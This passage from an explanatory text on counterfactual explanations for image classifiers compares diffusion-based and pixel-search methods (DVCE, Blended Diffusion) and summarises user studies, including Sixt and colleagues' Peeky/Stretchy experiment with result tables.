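Another test applies the same generator to two classifiers. The resulting images should differ if the classifier influences the changes, but look alike if the generator alone determines them. In Joshi and colleagues' hair-colour experiment with xGEMs, which used this design, the counterfactuals changed the person's apparent gender much more often for the biased classifier than for the ordinary one.

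Augustin and colleagues (2022) provide a looser comparison on ImageNet. They used the same diffusion model with a robust ResNet-50 and two ordinary networks, the Swin transformer and ConvNeXt. For the target class "tench", the images for all three classifiers showed people holding the fish. For "white shark", only the images for the robust network and the Swin transformer showed the bars of a diving cage. For "tiger cat", the images for both ordinary networks showed a tiger's face, and the training photographs for that class include tigers.

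The pictures therefore depend somewhat on the classifier. But these are a few selected examples, nobody planted the cues, and the ordinary networks' pictures also used the robust network's gradient. A count over many images would be more convincing.

Such a count would need to allow for chance, because a diffusion model gives a different picture each time it starts from new noise. *MaskDiME* measures this variation as the average perceptual distance between five runs on the same photograph, and reports it as diversity. The same number could be a baseline for comparing classifiers, since a difference between two classifiers means little unless it exceeds the difference between two runs on one classifier.

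Finding no difference is harder to interpret, because the two classifiers may use the same features or the generator may obscure the difference, as it does for A and B.

### Diffusion compared with a direct pixel search

Augustin and colleagues' 2022 paper also has the most direct comparison of the two approaches on photographs. They made pictures for the same robust ResNet-50 with DVCE, Boreiko and colleagues' pixel search, and an adapted version of Blended Diffusion. Only the pixel search worked without a generator. DVCE didn't need its cone because the classifier was already robust.

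Twenty unpaid researchers in machine learning and related fields rated the results. None worked on counterfactual images or had seen these pictures before. They judged 44 cases, each with the original photograph and one picture from each method in random order. For each case, they answered three questions: which pictures had meaningful features of the target class, which looked realistic, and which showed subtle but understandable changes. They could choose several pictures or none.

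| Measure | DVCE | Pixel search | Blended Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful features | 62.0% | 48.4% | 38.7% |
| Realistic | 34.7% | 24.6% | 52.2% |
| Subtle but understandable | 45.0% | 50.6% | 31.0% |
| FID between the two sets of classes | 17.6 | 25.6 | 27.9 |
| Perceptual distance from the original | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Average confidence in the target class | 0.932 | 0.945 | 0.825 |

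Blended Diffusion scored highest for realism partly because it failed to make the requested change. When the task was to turn a siamang, a black-furred gibbon, into a gorilla, it left the photograph practically unchanged. The result looked realistic to 80% of participants, but only 20% saw meaningful gorilla features in it. An unchanged photograph can score well for realism with human raters, as it can on FID.

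Adding the diffusion model to a robust classifier produced more meaningful and more realistic pictures than a pixel search did, but it also changed the images more. Augustin and colleagues give no error bars, and participants found barely a third of DVCE's pictures realistic. The study also doesn't show which method is more faithful. The classifier pushed the image towards a gorilla, but a diffusion model trained on photographs may complete a half-formed gorilla face with details that the classifier ignores. Participants would probably have counted those details as meaningful, because they were asked about the target class, not the classifier.

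The comparison needed to address the 2020 objection is harder to make because it involves two different classifiers, an ordinary one with a generator and a robust one without. If their pictures differ, the reason could be the generator, the robust training or both. Hvilshøj and colleagues' comparison has the same difficulty. Altmeyer and colleagues compared searches with and without a generator on identical networks and also measured faithfulness, but their image results are limited to small networks and handwritten digits.

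### Can people find out what the classifier uses?

In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) asked people directly which attributes a classifier used. A rating of how meaningful a picture looks is weak evidence of what its viewer has learned about the classifier. Goyal and colleagues' bird-teaching study didn't measure this either, since participants learned to recognise birds.

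One dataset consists of generated pictures of two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each made of eight blocks. The animals differ in the position of one pair of legs. When the legs are in an ambiguous position between the two, Stretchies are more often red and Peekies more often blue, so learning colour could help the classifier tell them apart. Block shape also correlates with the type of animal, but only in pictures where the legs already make the answer clear. Background and posture are unrelated to the type of animal.

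Sixt and colleagues controlled the image generator, so they could change one attribute at a time and record how often the classifier's answer changed. Measuring this is better than assuming that the classifier had learned every planted cue.

The classifier was an invertible network $\varphi$ followed by a linear layer with weights $w$. It turned a picture $x$ into a code $z = \varphi(x)$, and the counterfactual was

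$$\tilde{x} = \varphi^{-1}(z + \alpha w),$$

where $\alpha$ sets how far the classifier's score moves. The classifier thus served as its own generator. Participants saw rows of pictures in which the score gradually changed.

The comparison group saw a much simpler explanation, 50 ordinary pictures in five columns sorted by the classifier's output from "very certain" of one animal to "very certain" of the other. A third group saw pictures with regions highlighted to show concepts that an algorithm had found in the network. Sixt and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 240 people online, all with an academic degree. After they removed responses that showed serious misunderstandings, 62 people remained in the counterfactual group, 71 in the sorted-picture group and 59 in the concept group. Each person judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier,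 so guessing would be right half the time.

| Attribute | Changing it changed the answer | Correct with sorted pictures | Correct with counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 85.9% | 100% |
| Animal colour | 7.1% | 59.2% | 82.3% |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 93.0% | 90.3% |
| Background | 2.6% | 95.8% | 79.0% |
| Posture | 3.6% (bending) | 70.4% | 71.0% |
| All five | | 80.8% | 84.5% |

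Counterfactuals did not do significantly better overall ($p = 0.441$), although Sixt and colleagues had expected them to. They helped people notice the legs and the colour but made people worse at ruling out the background. These three differences were significant, but the tests for single attributes weren't in the registered plan. The concept group was right only 32.2% of the time, well below chance.

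The mistakes about the background came from slight background shifts in the pictures. A separate network measured these shifts at 0.045 on average along each row, compared with 0.662 for the legs. Twenty-one participants mentioned a background change, and 12 of them concluded that it mattered. They were partly right, because changing the background sometimes changed the classifier's answer. Sixt and colleagues count an attribute as relevant only if it changes the score in a consistent direction. By that standard, shape is relevant and bending is not, although the two changed the answer about equally often.

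The size of a visible change was also a poor guide to its importance. Shape changed by 0.624 in the counterfactuals and colour by only 0.440, yet colour changed the classifier's prediction nearly twice as often. If the two scales are comparable, ranking the attributes by how much they changed would put them in the wrong order, even though no separate generator was involved.
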